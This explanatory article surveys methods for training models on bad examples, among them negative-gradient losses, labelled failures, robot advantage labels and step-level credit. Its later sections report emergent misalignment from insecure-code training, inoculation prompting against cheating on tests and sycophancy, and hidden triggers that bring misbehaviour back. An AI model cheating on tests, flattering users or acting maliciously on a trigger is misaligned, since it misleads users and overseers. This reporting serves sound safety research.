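| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 31.4 |
| GRPO with correct answers only | 39.8 | not reported |
| GRPO | 41.1 | 33.9 |
| GRPO with NTHR | 41.9 | 36.3 |

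Removing the negative weights can make individual correct answers more likely, but it made the smaller model worse, so penalties that cause displacement do not always do more harm than good. However, the differences on that model are small. Most of NTHR's 0.8-point lead over GRPO comes from solving one more of the 30 problems on AIME, a competition for school students.

### Reference policies and bounded losses

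The simplest remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues found essential when learning from bad examples alone. Their penalty is a KL divergence with the reference policy first, so it becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to any action the reference policy might take. RLHF usually puts the new policy first, which protects much less against squeezing. For example, if the policy at the green light came to hold its speed every time, the divergence in this order would be only 0.36. In either order, a strong penalty also preserves the reference policy's bad behaviour.

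Another remedy is a loss with a floor. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+t^{\beta}\big),\qquad t=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The loss multiplies each plain negative-gradient update by a weight of $2t^\beta/(1+t^\beta)$, where $t$ is the bad answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. This weight approaches zero as the bad answer disappears. With $\beta=1$, it is 1 at the start, 0.67 once the answer is half as likely and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. But a harmful answer that started at 50% would still appear once in 200 times when its weight reached 0.02. The loss also doesn't control which answers gain the probability that the bad answer loses.

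### Weaker updates on unlikely answers

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the push only when the rejected answer is already unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's term in DPO's loss by

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's words. With their settings of $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.1$, the gate $g$ is almost 1 when $s$ is 0.3, exactly 0.5 when $s$ is 0.1, and 0.02 when $s$ is 0.02. The gate also slows the growth of the gap between the answers, so DPO keeps training on the preferred answer for longer.

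Mouiche and Bahi compared this with other changes to DPO on a 410-million-parameter model. IPO and Cal-DPO train toward fixed targets instead of an ever larger gap, and DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for every pair. The table shows how much each method changed the average log-probabilities.

| Method | Gap between answers | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
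| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

With the gate, the preferred answers became more likely and unrelated answers became only slightly less likely. The gap between preferred and rejected answers was smaller, however, because rejected answers fell by 7.3 units instead of 26.4. That still makes them about 1,500 times less likely, which is probably enough for most purposes. Cal-DPO got much of the benefit without a gate. The right threshold also depends on the model and the data. When the gate was combined with one other method, it hardly activated, and the preferred answers lost 5.4 units.

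*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. It proposes a different change to the updates, using an existing training technique that discourages steep curvature.

### Other divergences

DPO penalises leaving the reference policy, but this doesn't prevent displacement. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. If $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the KL divergence contributes $t\ln t$ for that answer, weighted by the old probability. This is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$, not at $t=1$. When the penalty covers all possible answers, it is still lowest when nothing changes, because they can't all become less likely at once. But Pipano and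 colleagues prove that DPO's loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the answers in the dataset. In that case, the best policy cuts every answer in the dataset to 37% of its old probability or less, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

They therefore look for penalties that are lowest at $t=1$ or above and still work in DPO's derivation. SquaredPO uses $\frac12(\ln t)^2$, which replaces DPO's implicit reward of $\beta\ln t$ with $\beta\,\frac{\ln t}{t}$. When an answer becomes a tenth as likely, its implicit reward falls by $23\beta$ instead of $2.3\beta$. A small drop in the rejected answer's probability then creates a large gap between the two answers' rewards, and a drop in the preferred answer's probability sharply lowers its reward.

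The new formula also limits how much the preferred answer can gain. The function $\frac{\ln t}{t}$ peaks at $t=e$, so the loss stops rewarding further increases once the preferred answer is 2.7 times as likely as before. This is a rise of 1 in log-probability, compared with the 40 that Ren and Sutherland saw from cloning. Pipano and colleagues report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts.

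### NFT: an implicit negative policy

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) turns training against wrong answers into ordinary imitation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones. If a share $r$ of its answers to a question is correct, then

$$r\,\pi^+ +(1-r)\,\pi^-=\pi_{\mathrm{old}},$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions of its correct and wrong answers. Suppose the model answers the question about primes with 9 half the time, 8 30% of the time and 10 20% of the time. Then $\pi^+$ always answers 9, and $\pi^-$ answers 8 60% of the time and 10 40% of the time.

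NFT trains a single model, $\pi^+_\theta$, and defines the negative policy from it by subtraction:

$$\pi^-_\theta=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}-r\,\pi^+_\theta}{1-r}.$$

Chen and colleagues train $\pi^+_\theta$ to predict the correct answers and $\pi^-_\theta$ to predict the wrong ones. Raising the probability of a wrong answer under $\pi^-_\theta$ lowers it under $\pi^+_\theta$. They use the same subtraction as SafeDICE, except that they can estimate the share of good data by checking several answers to each question.

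For a wrong answer, the loss is $-\ln\frac{1-rt}{1-r}$, where $t$ is now $\pi^+_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. With $r=0.5$, the loss can't fall below −0.69, and the push against the answer shrinks from 1 at the start to 0.05 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was. If the wrong answer becomes more likely, the penalty can grow without limit. Chen and colleagues cap it because they found that very large penalties hurt performance.

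They trained two models on mathematics problems and averaged the scores on six benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Cloning the model's own correct answers | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Wrong answers clearly helped, but cloning the correct ones gave about 80% of NFT's improvement. NFT requires a way to check answers and a known policy that produced them, so it can't use recordings of other people's bad driving. Chen and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights for each question, NFT and GRPO make the same update as long as the model hasn't changed since it wrote the answers. NFT therefore probably shares GRPO's problem with partly correct answers.

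### Training only against wrong answers

Negative gradients don't always cause damage. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. At each stage, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems and a program checked them. One version of the training used only the correct answers and another used only the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each resulting model solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

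| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only against wrong answers worked almost as well as GRPO when the model had a single attempt, and it kept the variety that helps when the model has many attempts. Training only on correct answers reduced that variety. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less certain, because the lead of 53.3% over 46.7% amounts to only two problems.

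A second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the non-reasoning mode. After training against wrong answers only, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems in one attempt, close to its 94.5% in the reasoning mode. Training on correct answers alone did not improve it.

These models could already solve most of the problems before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems given enough attempts, so when training made wrong answers less likely, plenty of right answers could become more likely. A policy cloned from bad drivers would have fewer good actions that could gain probability. Performance also declined after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but giving correct answers a small weight prevented this.

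### Fresh samples and old recordings

Zhu and colleagues' wrong answers came from the model itself during training, which makes a negative gradient safer in several ways. First, a model's own samples are usually answers to which it assigns high probability, and penalising such an answer tends to spread its probability among the alternatives, as the step against holding speed did. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis, gives this as the reason DPO often works better on a model's own answers.

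Bad actions also stop appearing in fresh samples once the model has learned to avoid them. If the policy speeds up 1% of the time, training penalises speeding up about once in 100 visits to the junction, and less often as it gets rarer. A recording of someone speeding up is penalised in every pass through the data, however unlikely the policy is to speed up. Beck and colleagues give an example in which the best steering angle is 1, the only recording shows a bad angle of −1, and the policy currently chooses −2. Every pass pushes the policy further left, away from the best angle. Sampling angles around −2 from the policy would instead show that those to the right were better.

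Zhu and colleagues' training also stops lowering a word's probability once it is 20% lower than when the model wrote the word. The word then receives no further penalty until the model writes a new answer containing it.

Fresh samples aren't completely safe, since Deng and colleagues found displacement with them too. Old examples can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the half of DPO's loss that covers rejected responses works against the desired result early in training, but may later help the model with inputs unlike its training data.

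Ren and Sutherland tried to make old examples behave more like fresh ones by first cloning both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one cloned only from preferred answers, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the same method. It reduced the damage to unrelated answers, but the preferred answers still lost 12.2 units of log-probability, about as much as with DPO alone.

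## Can a model learn from bad examples that are labelled as bad?

A designer can label good and bad demonstrations by quality, train a policy on all the labelled demonstrations with ordinary behaviour cloning, and ask only for good behaviour when using the policy. Every update raises the probability of a recorded action, so training never needs the negative gradients that can damage a model. But the policy also learns the bad behaviour, and may produce it if someone asks for it.

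### How a label separates two kinds of behaviour

Suppose 100 careful drivers and 100 reckless ones approach the green light from the earlier examples.

| Action | Careful drivers, labelled "good" | Reckless drivers, labelled "bad" | Cloned without labels | Cloned with labels, asked for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 60 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Ease off | 30 | 10 | 20% | 30% |
| Speed up | 10 | 30 | 20% | 10% |

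Without labels, the best-fitting policy averages the two groups. With labels, the policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,\text{label})$, and cloning fits each group separately.

Removing the reckless drivers would give the same last column, so this table doesn't show why anyone would keep them. Their data can help because a neural network uses most of the same parameters for both labels. Reckless drivers show what junctions look like and how a car responds to the steering wheel, and the network can use this when asked for good driving. For the same reason, their bad habits can also appear when the network is asked for good driving.

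### Target returns and quality tags

In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed turning reinforcement learning "upside down" by giving the policy the desired reward as an input. Decision Transformer (2021) did this with the type of network used in language models. A policy trained this way on drives with returns of 2, 5 and 10 can then be given 10 as the desired return.

One weakness of using returns as labels is that a bad decision can get a high return by luck. Suppose 100 drivers brake at an amber light and each gets a return of 10. Another 100 speed through, of whom 90 arrive early and get 12, while 10 crash and get −100. Only speeding produces a return of 12, so a policy conditioned on 12 always speeds. Its average return is 0.8, compared with 10 for braking.

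Similar work on language models includes CTRL (2019), which used tags to control the kind of text a model writes. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tagged text by quality in the pretraining data, the large body of text that a model learns from first. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that adding descriptions during pretraining can make a model better behaved.

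### Marking failed attempts in the prompt

A language-model agent solves a task by alternating written reasoning with actions such as using a calculator or a search engine. Developers often train a small agent to imitate a larger model's successful attempts. They discard the failed attempts, which can make up more than 60% of the data.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, trained a model on both successful and failed attempts at school mathematics problems, a method they call *negative-aware training*. They had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 problems three times each and checked its final answers. They then added a sentence to each problem, asking for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded and an incorrect one if it had failed. They trained Llama 2, a smaller model, to imitate all the attempts. In testing, the prompt always asked for a correct solution.

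The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests. The last two columns include 10,000 failures.

| Model size and number of successes | Successes only | With unlabelled failures | With labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13 billion parameters, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13 billion parameters, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

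In the first row, adding failures without labels gained 7.5 points, and labelling them gained only 1.3 more, so most of the benefit came from having more data. In the last row, unlabelled failures made the model worse, but labelled failures improved it by half a point.

The wording of the label hardly mattered, evidently because the label works by distinguishing the two groups of examples. In a separate comparison, the labels "correct" and "incorrect" gave an average of 63.6, and two random strings gave 64.0. Swapping the two words, so that the model was asked for incorrect answers in testing, gave 63.3.

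The source of the failures mattered much more. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with those of a fine-tuned Llama 2, labelled training gave 52.7 with 2,000 successes and 58.0 with 5,000, both worse than using no failures. A stronger model's failed attempt may contain a lot of good reasoning and one slip, so much of the original gain probably came from imitating a better reasoner. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), a paper on generating plausible wrong answers, cites a similar result from 2025, that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It also cites a 2026 finding that training directly on failed reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

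Training on labelled failures still taught the model some bad habits. A model trained only on successes misused its tools 3.6% of the time. Adding unlabelled failures raised this to 10.5%, and labelling them lowered it only to 7.9%. More detailed labels may help a little. On a set of questions that require several searches, dividing the failures into two grades raised the smaller model's share of exact answers from 28.8% to 29.8%.

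In a later version of the paper, *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), labelled training averaged 55.9 on the mathematics tests, compared with 49.6 for DPO and 51.1 for PPO. However, the models trained with DPO and PPO learned from their own exploration, while the model trained with labels could copy attempts written by GPT-3.5. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence on whether labels work better than negative gradients when both use the same data.

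### Labelling robot actions by advantage

A single label is too coarse for a long task, so *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) labels individual actions. Its model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

People first mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate value model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. An action's advantage is the progress it made minus the progress expected. Suppose the value model predicts 500 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 430. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction were 480, the advantage would be −30.

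During training, the policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" when an action's advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate every action given its label, and when deployed it always receives the positive label.

Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot. The model then clones demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive, and practises it. In some attempts, a person takes over to correct a mistake, and these corrections are always labelled positive. Amin and colleagues then retrain the value model and the policy on all the data for that task, and can repeat the process.

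They also leave out the label at random during training, so the same policy can act with or without it. This makes it possible to exaggerate the label's effect by sampling from

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\text{positive})}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this is the policy given the positive label. At the green light, with careful driving as the positive label, $\beta=2$ would raise the probability of easing off from 30% to 41% and cut the probability of speeding up from 10% to under 5%. Large values can make a robot's movements too extreme, so Amin and colleagues normally used $\beta=1$ and adjusted the threshold instead.

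The table compares the final policy with one that had cloned the task's demonstrations but had not yet learned from practice. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput rose by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
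| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled |

Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The T-shirt task used two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections. The box task used 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each of two rounds, and its throughput fell after the first round and then rose. One espresso run lasted 13 hours.

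Practice could also remove a specific fault. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues also tested advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted cloning, on the same T-shirt data. The method had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. They argue that weighting wastes data because it largely ignores the worse actions. This is plausible, but the weighted version started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. PPO also had much lower throughput, and it was stable only when restricted to very small updates.

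The method still requires people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also assumes that their corrections are always good.

### Steering away from likely failures

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) train one part of a robot's policy to predict actions that lead to failure, then steer the robot away from those actions. They call this adaptive failure-informed learning (AFIL).

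Many robot policies choose a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in several steps. AFIL uses two action generators, one trained on successes and the other on failures, which share the much larger network that processes images and instructions. The failures come from the robot policy's own attempts, so nobody has to list the ways of failing in advance. If the generators propose adjustments $v_s$ and $v_f$, AFIL uses

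$$v=v_s-\lambda v_f,\qquad \lambda=\alpha\,\big(1-\cos(v_s,v_f)\big).$$

When the two adjustments point the same way, the cosine is 1, so $\lambda$ is zero and the failure generator has no influence. This is useful early in a task, when successful and failed attempts both reach for the object.

For example, let $\alpha=1$, and suppose the success generator outputs $(1, 0)$, which is straight ahead, while the failure generator outputs $(0.8, 0.6)$, which veers left. The cosine is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the result is $(0.84, -0.12)$, about 8 degrees to the right. If the failure generator's output were $(0, 1)$, directly left, $\lambda$ would be 1 and the result would be 45 degrees to the right. Moving away from one failure in this way may be unsafe if there is another on the other side.

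Zheng and colleagues trained AFIL in simulation on 1,500 successes, 1,500 failures and 1,000 failures that a motion planner had corrected. The table shows success rates over 150 attempts at each task. Fixed guidance uses the same $\lambda$ throughout.

| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | With fixed guidance | AFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
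| Lift a peg upright | 70.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| Place a bowl, then a spoon | 38.6% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Place a can, then a banana | 39.3% | 56.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |

On average, corrected failures raised the success rate by 14 points, and AFIL's guidance raised it by another 10. A corrected failure is a good demonstration that starts from a bad situation, so more than half of the improvement came from showing the robot what to do. Without corrected failures, guidance still raised success on the bowl task from 38.6% to 50.7%. With $\alpha=5$, the success rate for stacking cubes fell to 76.0%, slightly below the rate without guidance.

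On three tasks with unfamiliar objects or cluttered scenes, adding guidance improved on the results from corrected failures by 7 to 9 points. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, AFIL averaged 98.4%, compared with 96.9% for the policy it was built on.

The real-robot test gives the clearest evidence for guidance because it used the same trained model with guidance on and off. The robot picked up a cube in 25 of 50 attempts without guidance and 46 of 50 with it. The test covered only one simple task with five starting positions, and most of the improvement came from two of them.

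### Narrow misconduct and broad misbehaviour

Unlabelled bad examples can teach a model to misbehave in ways the examples don't show. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also became more likely to express anti-human views and misbehave in other ways unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

Researchers have since produced it with other narrow data, including examples of cheating on tests, bad medical advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Tan and colleagues even found some of it after training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

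Their explanation is that bad examples can suggest a bad character. A set of insecure programs fits both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and training tends to move the model towards the broader trait. Context can prevent this. The same kind of code causes much less misalignment when the request in the training data asks for insecure code for educational purposes.

This may also explain why unlabelled failures mostly helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments. An agent that gets its sums wrong is incompetent, whereas one that hides a security flaw in a user's program looks malicious. Training a language model on unlabelled examples of an agent successfully doing harm is therefore probably more dangerous than training it on unlabelled examples of honest mistakes.

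### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses context to limit this spread. During training, developers request the unwanted trait in the prompt, so the bad example becomes an appropriate response. They remove that request when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

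They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, cheating and unpopular tastes. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code, cheated or expressed odd tastes when the prompt was removed after training, because it described the broad trait rather than these narrow ones.

Unlike negative-aware training, this method doesn't require anyone to sort the examples into good and bad. It also suits demonstrations that achieve the goal in a harmful way. For example, a designer could train a self-driving car on recordings of drivers who navigate well but run red lights, include an instruction to ignore red lights, and remove that instruction after training. The evidence so far comes from language models.

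Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, using data that taught a useful skill along with a fault.

| Training data | Fault | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass only the test shown | Cheating on tests | With two of four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than before training |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high score | Using ambience to guess the score | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
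| Replies that praise a user whose solution is always right | Agreeing with wrong solutions | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced the fault, with a small loss of skill |
| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Abuse | Four of five prompts reduced it more than a safety instruction given only in use |

The first result is surprising because every program in the training data was a cheat. The model probably learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat by default.

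### Why asking for a fault reduces it

Tan and colleagues propose that the training prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. In behaviour cloning, the push towards a demonstrated response is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. If a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 0.99. If the prompt raises that probability to 95%, the push is proportional to 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The capital letters are still unexpected, so the model continues to learn them.

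This fits several of the results. A prompt that described subtle errors in code reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then elicited Spanish about as well as a direct request did. The same method worked less well for an assistant called Alice, who used capital letters.

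Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that made a model show more of a fault before training usually suppressed that fault better afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The explanation doesn't account for the fifth case, where some prompts worked as inoculations even though none had made the original model cheat.

Small changes in wording can also matter. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Developers must also know about a fault in advance to inoculate against it. Preliminary tests suggested that the protection may wear off with longer training. Inoculation on clean data did little harm to the models' skills, although one model became worse at following instructions.

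Both papers tested only supervised training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation during a production model's reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90%. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so asking it to cheat can also lead it to find more ways to cheat.

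### When the behaviour returns

Inoculation can leave the unwanted trait attached to certain prompts instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues could bring back emergent misalignment in inoculated models with a short prompt about writing code, although the training prompts had not contained it. (The paper quotes it as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.)

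Riché and colleagues found the same problem with prompts that should have been harmless. After inoculation with a request to be malicious and evil, the model could misbehave when told "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". It could also misbehave when given prompts with a similar sentence structure, prompts that used "evil" innocently, or prompts related to the subject of the training data. Ordinary tests that don't include such prompts would make the model look safer than it is.

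Inoculation can also make a model more likely to comply with bad requests, as Wichers and colleagues found in two of six models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, became more likely both to cheat when asked and to comply with unrelated harmful requests.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model. They first train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait, then freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on data containing both the wanted and unwanted traits. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so the second needs to learn less of it to fit the data. They then discard the first and keep the second. AFIL also has a separate component for bad behaviour, but keeps using it and subtracts its proposals.

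An adapter can work even when a prompt can't make the model show the unwanted trait. In one test, a model was trained on French answers encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter according to its position in the word, to teach it French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't write in the cipher on request. With adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word during this training.

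In three tests for hidden triggers, inoculation prompting added many and the basic adapter added none. An automated search using 20 conversations with each model also found no new triggers in the adapter-trained models. Riché and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that there are none.

The basic adapter also suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training retain more of the wanted trait, but suppress the unwanted one less and leave more triggers. Across nine tests, the three versions had the best observed trade-offs, though the uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were than other methods. A control adapter with random weights had almost no effect, so the benefit depends on what the adapter has learned.

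### What a label cannot guarantee

Training on labelled bad examples deliberately teaches the model the bad behaviour, so anyone who can change the label may be able to request it. A robot trained with advantage labels can be given "Advantage: negative" just as easily as "Advantage: positive". That risk is reasonable when the result is a badly folded shirt, but not when it is instructions for making a weapon. When the information is dangerous, removing it from the training data is safer than labelling it.

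Training a model against dangerous text doesn't reliably stop it from producing that text either. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023), certain passwords appeared only in examples that trained a small model not to output them. In one setup, the model still guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance.

A label also cannot supply a good action that nobody has demonstrated. If every recorded driver who is over the stop line at a red light accelerates, a policy asked to drive well has no example to follow in that situation, whether those recordings are labelled "bad" or removed. The human corrections used to train π\*0.6 help fill this gap because they show good actions after the robot has already made a mistake.

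## Which parts of a failed attempt are worth keeping?

Most of a failed attempt can be worth copying, because a single mistake can make a long attempt fail. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 failed attempts by a language-model agent to fix software and judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes.

Suppose a driver heading for the airport makes ten decisions. Nine are sound, but the seventh is a wrong turn off the motorway, so the car arrives safely at a football stadium instead. Researchers have tried three ways of learning from failed attempts like this. One keeps the nine sound decisions and leaves out the wrong turn. Another keeps the whole drive as a demonstration of how to reach the stadium. The third keeps only the first six decisions and infers from them that the driver wanted to reach the airport.

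### The cost of labelling the whole attempt

Suppose a policy makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of the ten decisions, so it gets all ten right in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its drives. Suppose training on a step raises the probability of the right choice there by two percentage points if it copies a sound decision or penalises the wrong turn, and lowers it by two points otherwise.

| Treatment of the failed drive | Right choice at the nine sound steps | Right choice at the wrong turn | All ten right |
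|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise every step | 88% | 92% | 29.1% |
| Drop the drive | 90% | 90% | 34.9% |
| Copy every step | 92% | 88% | 41.6% |
| Copy every step except the wrong turn | 92% | 90% | 42.5% |

Suppose a failed drive contains nine sound decisions and one wrong turn. Penalising the whole drive makes the policy worse, because it loses more on the sound decisions than it gains on the wrong turn. Discarding the drive teaches the policy nothing. Copying all ten decisions is almost as good as copying only the nine sound ones. That would change if the policy had already learned the sound decisions from many successful drives, since the wrong turn would then be the main thing left to learn.

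### Mistakes inside successes

The label "success" is just as coarse. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) scored 1,136 successful attempts at 47 real software problems by comparing each one with other successful attempts at the same problem. It rated 20% as ideal, 69% as sound but imperfect, and 11% as "lucky passes", in which the agent might try similar edits until one worked, or make a partial fix that the tests happened to accept. Across eight models, lucky passes made up 0.5% to 23% of successes. The scoring is imperfect, since about an eighth of the attempts it labelled lucky were valid solutions that took an unusual route.

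*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks and found that 71% of the successful ones included a recovery from at least one error. A learner should ideally copy the recovery but not the error.

Copying the errors can make a model worse. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, took a model's correct solutions to math problems and inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers. Every solution still ended with the right answer, but a model trained on them did worse than the model that wrote the originals.

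### Measuring the value of each step

Setlur and colleagues estimate a step's value by having the model finish the solution many times from that point. If $Q_i$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after step $i$, the step's advantage is

$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}.$$

Suppose a solution ends in a wrong answer, and the chances of reaching the right answer after each of its five steps are 60%, 62%, 58%, 4% and 4%. The fourth step has an advantage of −54 percentage points, so that is where the solution went wrong. The fifth step's arithmetic may be correct, but its advantage is zero because it leaves the chance of success unchanged.

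For each problem, Setlur and colleagues took eight wrong solutions and cut each off after the first step with the lowest $Q$. They used DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, with the shortened solution as the rejected answer and a correct solution as the preferred one. They prove that, for suitably chosen pairs that share every step before the mistake, DPO has the same best policy as cloning with each step weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. In these pairs, the shared steps cancel out of the loss. In most of their experiments, however, the correct solution was a separate one, so training still penalised the sound steps before the mistake and left out only the steps after it.

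Even so, on models with 7 billion parameters, the method gave about the same improvement as training on correct solutions to eight times as many problems. Training on only the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to just doubling the number of problems. Ordinary DPO, which pairs complete right and wrong solutions, did no better than cloning correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues later got large gains from training against whole wrong answers, but they collected fresh answers at every stage.

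Researchers have since applied step-level credit to agents. Slinko and colleagues describe SWEET-RL (2025), which trains a critic on pairs of attempts and requires its overall score to be the sum of its scores for individual steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tests a step-level measure of progress by using it to look for the step that caused an attempt to fail.

### Asking a critic to mark the steps

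It's easy to restart a mathematics solution from the middle, but a recorded drive can't be restarted. Instead of restarting attempts, Slinko and colleagues have a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each failed attempt and label every step good, unnecessary or harmful. The model in training then clones every step except the harmful ones. The harmful steps stay in the text it reads, so it can still learn what to do after such a mistake. In the airport example, the policy would learn how to drive on the road beyond the wrong turn without learning to take the turn.

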